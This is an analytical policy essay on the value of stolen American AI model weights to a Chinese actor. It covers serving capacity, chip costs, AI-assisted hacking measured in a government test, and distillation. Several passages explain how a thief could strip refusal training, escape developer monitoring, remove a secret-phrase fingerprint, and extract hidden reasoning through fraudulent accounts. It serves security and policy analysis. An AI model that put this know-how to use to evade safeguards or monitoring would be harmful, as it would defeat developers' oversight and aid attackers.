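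K3 has slightly more active parameters than the lighter stolen model, so an operator could replace K3 at about the same cost per token and gain the full difference in quality. In July 2026 that difference was fairly small on most of the tests Moonshot published. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 70 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3. Moonshot also acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience". It chose the tests and ran many of them itself, so the true gap may be larger. American developers also have stronger unreleased models, and stealing one would bring a larger gain.

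Most users seem unwilling to pay much for extra quality. Cunningham estimates that V4 Flash handles 70% of DeepSeek's agent traffic. In the week ending 15 November 2026, its successor, V4.1 Flash, processed 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. That was more than any other model there. A stolen model would be most useful for the minority of tasks that cheap models can't do.

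### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek run short

Moonshot's launch of K3 is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. Moonshot lawfully held the weights of a near-frontier model that it knew thoroughly, so it had no porting problem and no need for secrecy. It still couldn't meet demand for the model.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July. The company said demand in the previous 48 hours had come close to the limits of its capacity (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In its Chinese statement, it promised to devote all available computing resources to existing subscribers and to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*).

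Demand for K3 came despite its price. Moonshot charged programmers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike DeepSeek's R1, was not a cheap substitute for American models. K3 was also slow, at about 33 tokens a second.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, which allowed other companies to serve the model on their own chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes openness as a way to turn outside computing power into an advantage. A thief who wanted the same help would have to give the stolen weights to many companies.

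Capacity was still tight in October, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Some customers paying 199 yuan a month (about $28) came close to their limits after a few complex tasks, 01Founder reported. A developer who compared old and new 699-yuan subscriptions found that the old one allowed nearly twice as much use. The test covered only 49 requests, so it is weak evidence of how much Moonshot had cut its limits overall.

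DeepSeek ran short of computing power in November. Its free app and website began to limit daily use, and some people reached the limit in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). DeepSeek also cut the maximum input length to about 40,000 characters and stopped users from continuing some old conversations. 南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026) cites analysts who think DeepSeek wanted to free the memory used by idle conversations. It also reports ten service failures since the start of October, one of which lasted more than four hours.

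The limits on free users did not apply to DeepSeek's paid API, as 第一财经's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026) notes. Weekly use of V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter had nearly quadrupled in two months, and DeepSeek's capacity had not kept up. If DeepSeek served all of that OpenRouter traffic itself, it would process about 8.5 trillion tokens a day. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day running V4 Flash, so OpenRouter traffic alone could use half or more of that capacity.

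Both cases show that a single Chinese company can have an excellent model and too few chips to meet demand. They are weaker evidence of what China as a whole could do. Moonshot and DeepSeek also need chips to develop their next models, and outsiders don't know how they divide their chips between development and serving users. In almost any country, a free service such as DeepSeek's app will attract more use than a company wants to pay for. A state that considered a stolen model important enough could take chips from several companies at once.

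If Beijing set aside 500,000 Ascends, a third of Huawei's expected output in 2026, and they performed as well as DeepSeek's, they could process 47 to 74 trillion tokens a day with the lighter stolen model. That is 9% to 15% of China's consumption in June. It would be enough for everyone in China to chat with the model, but for only 2 to 4 million heavy users of agents, or several times as many with good caching. Alibaba, Tencent and the chips' other owners would lose the customers or research those chips now support. I know of no evidence that Beijing has pooled chips in this way. But DeepSeek alone reportedly plans to deploy at least 160,000 Ascends, so a fleet of this size may soon be possible without government orders.

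### Does the cost of running it cancel the saving?

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights could become less valuable as AI companies spend more on inference. In his scenario, the computing power used for training levels off at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, while the amount used to answer each question rises 100-fold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold each year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, and serving the model as widely as its developer did would cost far more than the theft had saved.

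Cunningham estimates that training a model like K3 would take 49 days on 50,000 Ascends, or about 2.5 million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). The whole development programme would take at least 12 million. DeepSeek's 16,000 chips would use that much in about two years of serving, and Beijing's hypothetical fleet of 500,000 would use it in less than a month. By this rough test, Ord is right that serving a model of K3's size nationwide would soon use more chip time than the theft had saved.

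The result changes if the stolen model took much more computing power to train. A final run of 10^27 operations, a guess at the scale of Anthropic's Mythos, would take about 100 million chip-days on Ascends. Including the rest of development, the total would be around 500 million chip-days. Serving the model on the 500,000 chips would take nearly three years to use that much computing power, so the theft would save a lot of it even for a thief serving hundreds of millions of people.

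Ord's argument also depends on companies using the extra inference to answer customers' questions. He also discusses the possibility that they use it during training. Modern reinforcement learning, for example, spends most of its time generating answers, according to Cunningham. The benefits of that inference end up in the weights, so thieves would get them without running that inference themselves.

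Ord's point about numbers is more convincing. If answering each question takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can answer only 1% as many questions. The lighter stolen model could then serve 500,000 to 800,000 people instead of 50 to 80 million. An American developer's costs would rise just as much, but it has many more chips and can buy new ones. Heavier use of inference therefore makes export controls more effective against a thief who wants to run a mass service, but it does much less to stop one who needs good answers to a few important questions.

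### Could a thief sell it openly?

In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee argues that a thief wouldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model because the original developer could charge less. The developer has more chips and spreads its costs over more customers. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale, but he expects its developer would respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief.

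His example is Russia, which has far fewer AI chips than China. The argument is weaker for a Chinese company. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in mainland China, so a thief there would not compete directly with them. Running costs also seem low compared with prices. Shan and colleagues estimate that V4 costs about $0.16 per million output tokens on Nvidia's best systems. Even if a stolen model needed twice as much computing power per token as V4 and Chinese hardware cost ten times as much to use, the cost would be about $3 per million, a fifth of what Moonshot charged for K3's output.

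The more serious competitor would be K3. A Chinese cloud company can run K3 lawfully, subject to Moonshot's licence, and any chips it used for a stolen model would be unavailable for K3. It would profit from the theft only if customers paid more for the stolen model, which some might. The Chinese research institute found that leading foreign models released in 2026 cost nearly nine times as much as Chinese ones on average, and people still buy them. But part of that price pays for training and brand, and a thief would have trouble advertising the model as Claude.

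Banerjee also points out that the developer could identify its model if a thief offered it publicly. The developer might train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If a suspicious Chinese service gave the same response, that would be strong evidence of theft. Other similarities would be much weaker evidence, because Chinese companies have allegedly trained their own models on huge numbers of answers from American ones. A model trained that way might write like Claude, but it would be unlikely to give the secret response if the phrase never appeared in those answers.

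The thief could try to remove the hidden response with further training, but without knowing the phrase it couldn't easily check whether this had worked. A company caught this way would risk American sanctions and the loss of the overseas computing power that Chinese developers depend on. For a large company such as ByteDance or Alibaba, that would probably cost more than a somewhat better chatbot could earn. A government agency that kept the model on its own network would run much less risk, because the American developer couldn't send the phrase to the model.

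## What could be done with only a few running copies?

A Chinese agency could run a stolen model on about 64 chips and use it for a few valuable tasks, such as finding flaws in an adversary's software. In a British government test published in December 2026, a leading American model broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. US chip controls can do little to prevent use on this scale. The agency's gain would depend on how much better the stolen model was than the Chinese models it can already download.

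### Work that needs few chips

A company that serves the public needs more chips as it gains users, but an agency looking for a flaw in widely used software has to find it only once, and may then be able to enter the networks of thousands of organisations.

A 3-terabyte stolen model would need about 64 linked chips, the minimum that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. An agency buying so few could choose Nvidia chips, so the model would need little porting. At the prices in the two largest smuggling cases covered by Epoch AI, 64 H200s would cost about $1 million.

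Intelligence analysis involves more reading. If an agency had intercepted a million documents of 3,000 tokens each, 64 Ascends could process them in 8 to 12 hours with the lighter stolen model (100 billion active parameters) or 20 to 30 hours with the heavier one (250 billion), by the throughput estimates in the previous section. Processing all of a country's phone and internet traffic would take far more chips. The agency could instead sort that traffic with a small Chinese model and pass only the promising documents to the stolen one.

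There is less evidence on weapons research. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A state weapons programme employs experts, who would probably gain less from basic guidance than novices would. A model that can do difficult research might still help them, but they would also need materials, laboratories and experiments.

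Researchers linked to the Chinese military have already built on American weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that they had adapted Llama 13B, a small model that Meta had published, into ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military use. Meta said its terms prohibited such use. The researchers did not say whether the military had put ChatBIT into service, so the case is evidence of interest but little evidence of any military benefit. Today they would have little reason to use Llama because they could start from much stronger Chinese models.

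### A test of AI hacking

The best measurement of what a few copies could do comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run they completed, without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and experts reviewed its security design. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

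GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article on the findings. Its median cost was $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, at a median cost of $429. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different prompting.

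The test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- The network had automatic security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an intruder who was already inside would start.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That left the models fewer ways in, but also less to search.

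AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A thief could remove most safeguards too, so the test is a better guide to what a thief could do than to what a ChatGPT customer could do with the safeguards on.

The absence of defenders is the most serious limitation, because a real intruder has to avoid detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on evasion, so the newer model was much better at attacking but barely better at staying hidden. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

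Many real targets are not fully hardened. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the newest models could quite possibly break into some British companies' networks, given the security the agency usually sees (陈, 2026, *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*). AISI regards its result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

### How much chip time an attack takes

AISI's $168 can be converted into chip time only roughly, for example by estimating how many tokens it buys. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, 100 million tokens of work on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, $168 buys about 200 million tokens. One Ascend could process 94 to 150 million tokens a day with the lighter stolen model, so an attack would take 1.3 to 2.1 chip-days. With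 the heavier model, it would take 3.6 to 5.3 chip-days.

Rental prices lead to a similar estimate. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, $168 pays for 56 to 84 hours on one chip, or between two and four days.

On these figures, a single 64-chip system could carry out 12 to 48 attacks like the one on Zero Energy every day. The real number would probably be lower, because a small team might not send enough requests at once to use the chips efficiently. But even if each attack tied up all 64 chips for a whole day, 1,000 chips could carry out 1,000 attacks in about two months. Those 1,000 chips are less than 0.1% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. To prevent such attacks by limiting chips, the United States would have to deprive China of nearly all of them.

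More chips would still help. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, the model kept getting further into simulated networks as AISI raised its token limit to a maximum of 100 million. AISI expected the model to do better still with more tokens. An agency with 100,000 chips would probably find more flaws than one with 1,000, so chip controls may limit how many targets China could attack at once.

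### Freedom from the developer

A thief could also do things that an API customer cannot. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and watches how customers use them. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company applies stricter refusals and wider monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security professionals.

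A jailbreak that works 8.5% of the time might be enough for someone who needs one answer. It is much less useful for an agent that has to work for several hours, because each step is another chance for the model to refuse or for the monitoring system to detect the jailbreak.

None of these limits would constrain a thief. The developer's monitoring and account bans would not apply to a stolen copy, and AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training. If the developer stores separate weights for a more permissive version, a thief might steal those and have even fewer restrictions to remove. Any filtering of dangerous material from the training data would be harder to undo, because removing the model's refusals would not supply the missing knowledge.

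The developer also couldn't cut off a thief's access. A Chinese agency with its own copy of Fable 5 or Mythos could have kept using it in June 2026, when Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Secrecy may matter even more to an intelligence service. An agency that asks an American company's model about a particular power grid or a captured document reveals its interests to that company, and possibly to the US government. With its own copy, it could run the model on a network with no outside connection and give it classified material.

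### What Chinese models can already do

Chinese agencies can already get much of this freedom legally by downloading K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese developer Z.ai) and running it privately. The main advantage of a stolen American model would be greater capability.

AISI's July study compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with American models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro did about as well as the older Opus 4.5. AISI put the Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading American ones. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, and when V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI got around the refusal by asking again a few times.

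The gap was wider in longer attacks. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest American models for cyberattacks even when Anthropic released it. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack.

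AISI considers the evidence from the long attacks weaker because it used fewer tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking knowledge or because it loses track of a long plan. The study probably understates what the Chinese models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. AISI also published the study before Moonshot released K3's weights.

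Running a cheaper model more times can partly make up for its lower ability. At DeepSeek's prices, 100 million tokens with V4 Pro cost $1.19, so $168 would pay for about 140 attempts of that length. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 140 attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts would not help if the model always failed at the same step.

Repeated attempts are most practical when an agency is looking for flaws in software it has copied to its own computers, because failures there alert nobody, while each failed attempt on a live network could alert the defenders. A stolen model would therefore probably help most in long attacks on live networks, where the Chinese models in AISI's study were weakest. But GPT-6 Astra improved least at evading detection, so it is unclear how much of that advantage would remain against a well-defended target.

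Many attackers do not need the best model. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Against an organisation that has neglected basic security, a stolen American model might add little to what a free Chinese one can do.

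A few months' difference between models can matter a great deal against better-defended organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, only a few months newer, did so in every completed run. 陈 reports that the NCSC thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download, will probably have similar abilities by 2027. Until then, companies with access to the American models can use them to find and fix their own weaknesses. A Chinese agency that stole one of those models could start looking for the same weaknesses straight away.

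## How much better a teacher are stolen weights than an API account?

Chinese developers already train their models on the outputs of American models, which they get through API accounts. The stolen weights of a leading model would work better for this, because a thief could use the American model to score each token a Chinese model writes, which ordinary APIs don't offer, and the American developer could never cut off access. This training would take a few days on one large Chinese company's chips. Chip controls would matter much more when that company trained a new model large enough to absorb the American model's abilities.

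A thief who holds the American model would still have reason to train a student, because few Chinese companies could serve the stolen model widely and a student can take much less computing power to run. A student the size of DeepSeek's V4 Flash would process about seven times as many tokens a day on the same Huawei chips as the lighter stolen model (100 billion active parameters). It would run on software that Chinese engineers have already tuned, and its owner could sell it openly with much less risk of exposure than if they sold the stolen model.

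### Three ways to teach a model

The simplest kind of distillation uses only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of questions, and the student trains on the answers as it would on any other text. At each token, the training program checks what probability the student gave to the token that the teacher wrote, and adjusts the student's weights to raise it. Formally, the program minimises

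$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the question, *y* is the teacher's answer and *t* is a position in that answer. Anyone with an account can do this. DeepSeek did it with its own R1 model: it trained small Qwen and Llama models on R1's written-out reasoning, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on a platform where developers share models.

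The text leaves out most of what the teacher computed. Before each token, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and the software then draws one. Suppose the teacher gives "Therefore" 70%, "So" 20% and "But" 10%, and the software draws "Therefore". A student that trains on the text learns only that "Therefore" came next. A student that trains on the whole distribution also learns that "So" was a reasonable choice and "But" a poor one. The usual measure of the difference between the two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

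$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match exactly and grows as they differ more. If the student gave the three words 50%, 10% and 40%, the divergence would be about 0.24.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up by the American AI company Thinking Machines, points out that with enough text, a student would reach the same target without seeing the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher answered the same question hundreds of times, the answers would show how often it chose "Therefore", "So" or "But". Seeing the full distribution means the student needs less text, but it teaches nothing that enough text couldn't.

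Both methods train the student only on situations that the teacher gets into, so the student doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes the teacher would never make. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice rarely reaches, and compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and hearing only who won.

On-policy distillation is closer to having a strong player grade each of the novice's own moves. The student writes the answer. The teacher reads it and computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose. The program then minimises the KL divergence with the two models swapped, on the student's text:

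$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}})$$

Many developers simplify this by looking only at the token the student wrote, so that the penalty at each position is

$$\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)$$

In the example, a student that wrote "But" would get a penalty of log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4, while one that wrote "Therefore" would get a small reward.

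On-policy distillation in this form practically requires the weights. To use the ordinary KL divergence, a developer can make do with the teacher's probabilities for its most likely tokens, which some APIs have revealed. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* explains that the swapped version requires the teacher's probabilities for the tokens that the student favours. Chat APIs generally don't let a developer submit the student's text and get those probabilities back.

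### What the experiments found

The best-known measurements come from Alibaba's Qwen team. Thinking Machines quotes them and adds its own. Both tested small models on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems for American high-school students.

| Training | AIME 2024 score | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen team: teacher's text | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU-hours more |
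| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU-hours more |
| Thinking Machines: teacher's text, 400,000 prompts | 60% | 1.2 × 10^21 operations |
| Teacher's text, 2 million prompts (extrapolated) | About 70% | 4.9 × 10^21 operations |
| 400,000 prompts, then on-policy distillation | 70% | 1.7 × 10^20 operations more |

On-policy distillation beat reinforcement learning at a tenth of the cost. In the Thinking Machines test, it gained ten points with about 77,000 prompts, while training on teacher-written text would have needed about 1.6 million additional prompts for the same gain. The teacher did about a fortieth as much work because it only had to read and score what the small student wrote.

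These numbers somewhat overstate how well the method works. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the teachers and students were all Qwen models. The teacher in the Thinking Machines run was a finished model of the same size as the student, so the run shows that post-training transfers easily between models but gives little evidence about whether a student can learn the abilities of a model many times larger.

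*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring one sampled token per position with scoring the student's 1, 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. The single sampled token did about as well as the larger sets, and only the version restricted to the student's top choice did clearly worse. A thief would therefore gain much more from being able to score the student's own text with the stolen model than from seeing the model's complete list of probabilities. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) also skips the full list, keeping just 16 tokens per position because the whole vocabulary would require far more data from the teacher.

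Li and colleagues then trained the same student, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using two different teachers. One was the same size as the student but had further training with reinforcement learning. The other had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher on maths. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between it and the small teacher, but none of the gap between it and the larger one. The researchers think this is because the larger teacher had learned from the same material as the student.

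A reverse test used the improved small model as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost nearly everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. With the larger teacher, the student fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored higher than the student did. Distillation copies the teacher's behavior whether or not it is an improvement, so a thief would have to choose carefully which subjects to distill.

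An American model would probably have something new to teach a Chinese one, since its developer has spent months on reinforcement learning with tasks that no Chinese model has trained on. But it would also write differently from the student. Li and colleagues found that a student learned less from a teacher with an unfamiliar style than from an equally capable teacher with a similar one. They overcame this by training the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before starting on-policy distillation. Chinese companies that have trained on Claude's answers have already taken that step, so they would be better placed than others to use Claude's weights.

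Differences between the two models' tokenizers would be another obstacle. If "Therefore" is one token for the teacher and two for the student, their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Engineers can match the two vocabularies but lose some accuracy. A company could also build its next model with the stolen tokenizer, but that would be a conspicuous clue to the theft.

Chinese developers already know how to do on-policy distillation. Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek and Z.ai used it to train DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, with their own models as teachers. Each teacher was usually a version of the same model that had become better at one subject through extra reinforcement learning. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how a program can send each question to the teacher for its subject. A company could add a stolen American model to such a system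 as the teacher for software engineering, for example, and keep its own teachers for everything else.

### What an account already provides

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted about 190 million more. It attributed 151 million of these to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, 3.4 million to Z.ai in 17 days and 0.4 million to Xiaomi in 20 days. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

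Not all of these exchanges were strictly teaching material. Z.ai used most of its own to clean up data it had already collected, and Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, so it may have an incentive to overstate the total, but it could count only the exchanges it detected on its own models.

The volume is very large for fine-tuning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in the February count contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion. Returns also fall quickly. In the Thinking Machines test, a student had to train on five times as much teacher text to gain ten points. A company with 100 billion tokens of Claude's answers would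 therefore gain little from another 100 billion of the same kind.

Money is not much of an obstacle either. At the rate the UK's AI Security Institute paid for agent work with Claude Opus, 200 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $1.7 million. The bigger obstacle for account holders is what the developer refuses to sell or decides to stop selling.

Stolen weights would give a thief the full chains of reasoning that leading models write before they answer, while American developers show customers a summary at most. The weights produce this reasoning as ordinary text, and the developer's serving software hides it. Anthropic found that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all tried to obtain the hidden reasoning. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests looking for a way to get it, and Anthropic rejected the vast majority. Some reasoning does leak. *Stolen AI Reasoning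 Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers at the security firm Xint move reasoning from one model to another.

An account holder can ask an American model to grade a student model's answers. The student gets one grade per answer, as in reinforcement learning, instead of a score for every token. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

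Stolen weights could give a developer the strongest model as a teacher, while safeguards can limit an API user to a weaker one. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which is not open to the public. Z.ai tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker.

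A company that depends on API accounts has to keep rebuilding its access, and it can't be sure of having a teacher when its next model needs one. Anthropic bans accounts, requires some users to verify their identity and blocks requests that look like distillation. In the campaigns it disclosed in February, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security. The defences have tightened since then.

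Accounts have advantages too. American chips run the model, which leaves Chinese chips free for other uses, as CNAS notes. Account holders also get each new model on the day it comes out. In the February campaigns, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

### Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's denial

Reuters reported in November 2026 that American safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next model. Z.ai is a capable developer and could legally have learned from the published weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If it still lost time when American models became harder to reach, those Chinese models were not an adequate substitute.

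A private copy of an American model would have removed this cause of delay. It would also have produced the material much faster than Z.ai could through accounts. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai come to about 34 billion tokens, at 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascend chips could process that many in about an hour, even if the teacher model needed five times as much computing power per token as V4 Pro.

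The delay is weak evidence of how much time a copy of the weights would save, because safeguards caused only part of it and Z.ai would have needed many chips for the rest of the work anyway. It is better evidence that access matters at all, which is hard to establish in other ways.

Moonshot, however, denies that K3 relied on distillation. Anthropic's 23 million exchanges took place in the three months up to and including K3's release in July, so Moonshot may have collected many of them too late for K3, or for some other purpose. Anthropic says Moonshot built a system for extracting Claude's reasoning to train its models, and Moonshot's denial doesn't rule out that K3 was trained on some of it. If the denial is accurate, Moonshot came within three points of Fable 5 on a software engineering test without much help from an American model, and stolen weights would be worth less to it.

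Outsiders can't determine how much distillation helped Chinese models by testing the models. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing the strengths of Chinese and American models doesn't help much. Chinese models do best on coding and science tests, but that could be either because they learned from Claude or because their developers concentrated on those subjects.

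CNAS argues that experienced firms in a highly competitive market would not keep distilling if it weren't worthwhile. That is fair, but it shows only that distilling is worth a few million dollars, which is a low price. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

### What the teaching would cost in chips

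Lambert's estimate implies 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so 10,000 is a cautious assumption. At that length, the 200 million exchanges in Anthropic's count come to 2 trillion tokens. The heavier stolen model needs about five times as much computing power per token as V4 Pro. With that model as the teacher, DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascend chips would generate 2 trillion tokens in two to three days. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, the same number of exchanges would take five to eight days.

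Those rates assume a normal mix of reading and writing. A teacher that mostly writes would be slower, but even at a tenth of the speed, 2 trillion tokens would take three to five weeks.

The student then has to train on the material. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a student like K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would need about 1.2 × 10^24 operations to go through 2 trillion tokens once. That is a twentieth of Cunningham's estimate for K3's final pre-training run. It would take roughly 130,000 Ascend chip-days, or about eight days on DeepSeek's fleet. Several passes and some failed attempts could extend that to a month or two.

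| Step | Ascend chip-days |
|---|---|
| Heavier stolen teacher produces 2 trillion tokens | 33,000–52,000 |
| K3-size student trains on them once | About 130,000 |
| Final pre-training run for a K3-size student | About 2.5 million |
| Whole development programme for a K3-size student | At least 12 million |
| Final pre-training run of 10^27 operations | About 100 million |

On-policy distillation would probably put even less load on the teacher, because the smaller student would generate the text and the teacher would only process it. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which doesn't depend on scarce HBM, would suit the teacher's work.

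Teacher and student also don't need fast links to each other, because only text and scores pass between them. A company could run the stolen teacher on smuggled Nvidia chips and train the student on Huawei's, or put them in different buildings. It could also keep the stolen weights on an isolated network at home and train the student abroad. The 2 trillion tokens would take up about 8 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives, and the overseas data centre would not need the weights. Just Security reports that Chinese labs have already carried training data to offshore clusters by hand. The November 2026 rule on remote access would close off much of this overseas route.

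Chip controls therefore hardly limit the teaching, but they do limit the pre-training of the student. For a model of K3's size, pre-training takes 50 to 75 times as many chip-days as producing the lessons. For one trained with 10^27 operations, it takes thousands of times as many. For now, Chinese companies can skip pre-training by using an existing student, since any of them can download K3 or V4 Pro and teach it more. The controls would start to limit them when those models had learned what they could from the stolen one and further progress required a larger student.

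### What a student can't take in

How much a smaller student model can learn depends on where the American model's lead comes from. If most of the lead comes from reinforcement learning, which teaches skills such as planning a long piece of code or checking one's own work, distillation should transfer much of it. Li and colleagues found this pattern in small models, and the Qwen results suggest that distillation can replace much of the expensive reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model got better at biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either, which suggests that general reasoning carries over.

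If the American lead comes mostly from very large pre-training runs, a student model would have more trouble catching up. A large model can store more obscure facts and handle more unusual situations than a small one, and a few million examples from the teacher would cover only some of them. American developers don't publish how much each stage of training contributes to their models' ability, so outsiders can only guess, and the proportions could change from one generation to the next.

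The larger teacher's failure in Li and colleagues' test is weak evidence that scale doesn't transfer. That teacher scored barely above the student's target and had learned from similar data. A frontier American model would be far ahead of its student and would have learned from different data.

A company with the weights could also try having the teacher write or rewrite most of the student's pre-training text, which is impossible through accounts. By Cunningham's assumptions, K3's pre-training would have used about 38 trillion tokens. Collecting that much through accounts would take nearly 4 billion exchanges, 20 times Anthropic's September count. Producing it with a stolen copy of the heavier teacher would take about 0.6 to 1 million Ascend chip-days at serving speed, and several times more if the teacher wrote everything from scratch. This would make better use of scarce chips, but the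 company would still need them to pre-train the student. One model's writing is also less varied than the internet, so a student trained on little else might have a narrower range than the teacher.

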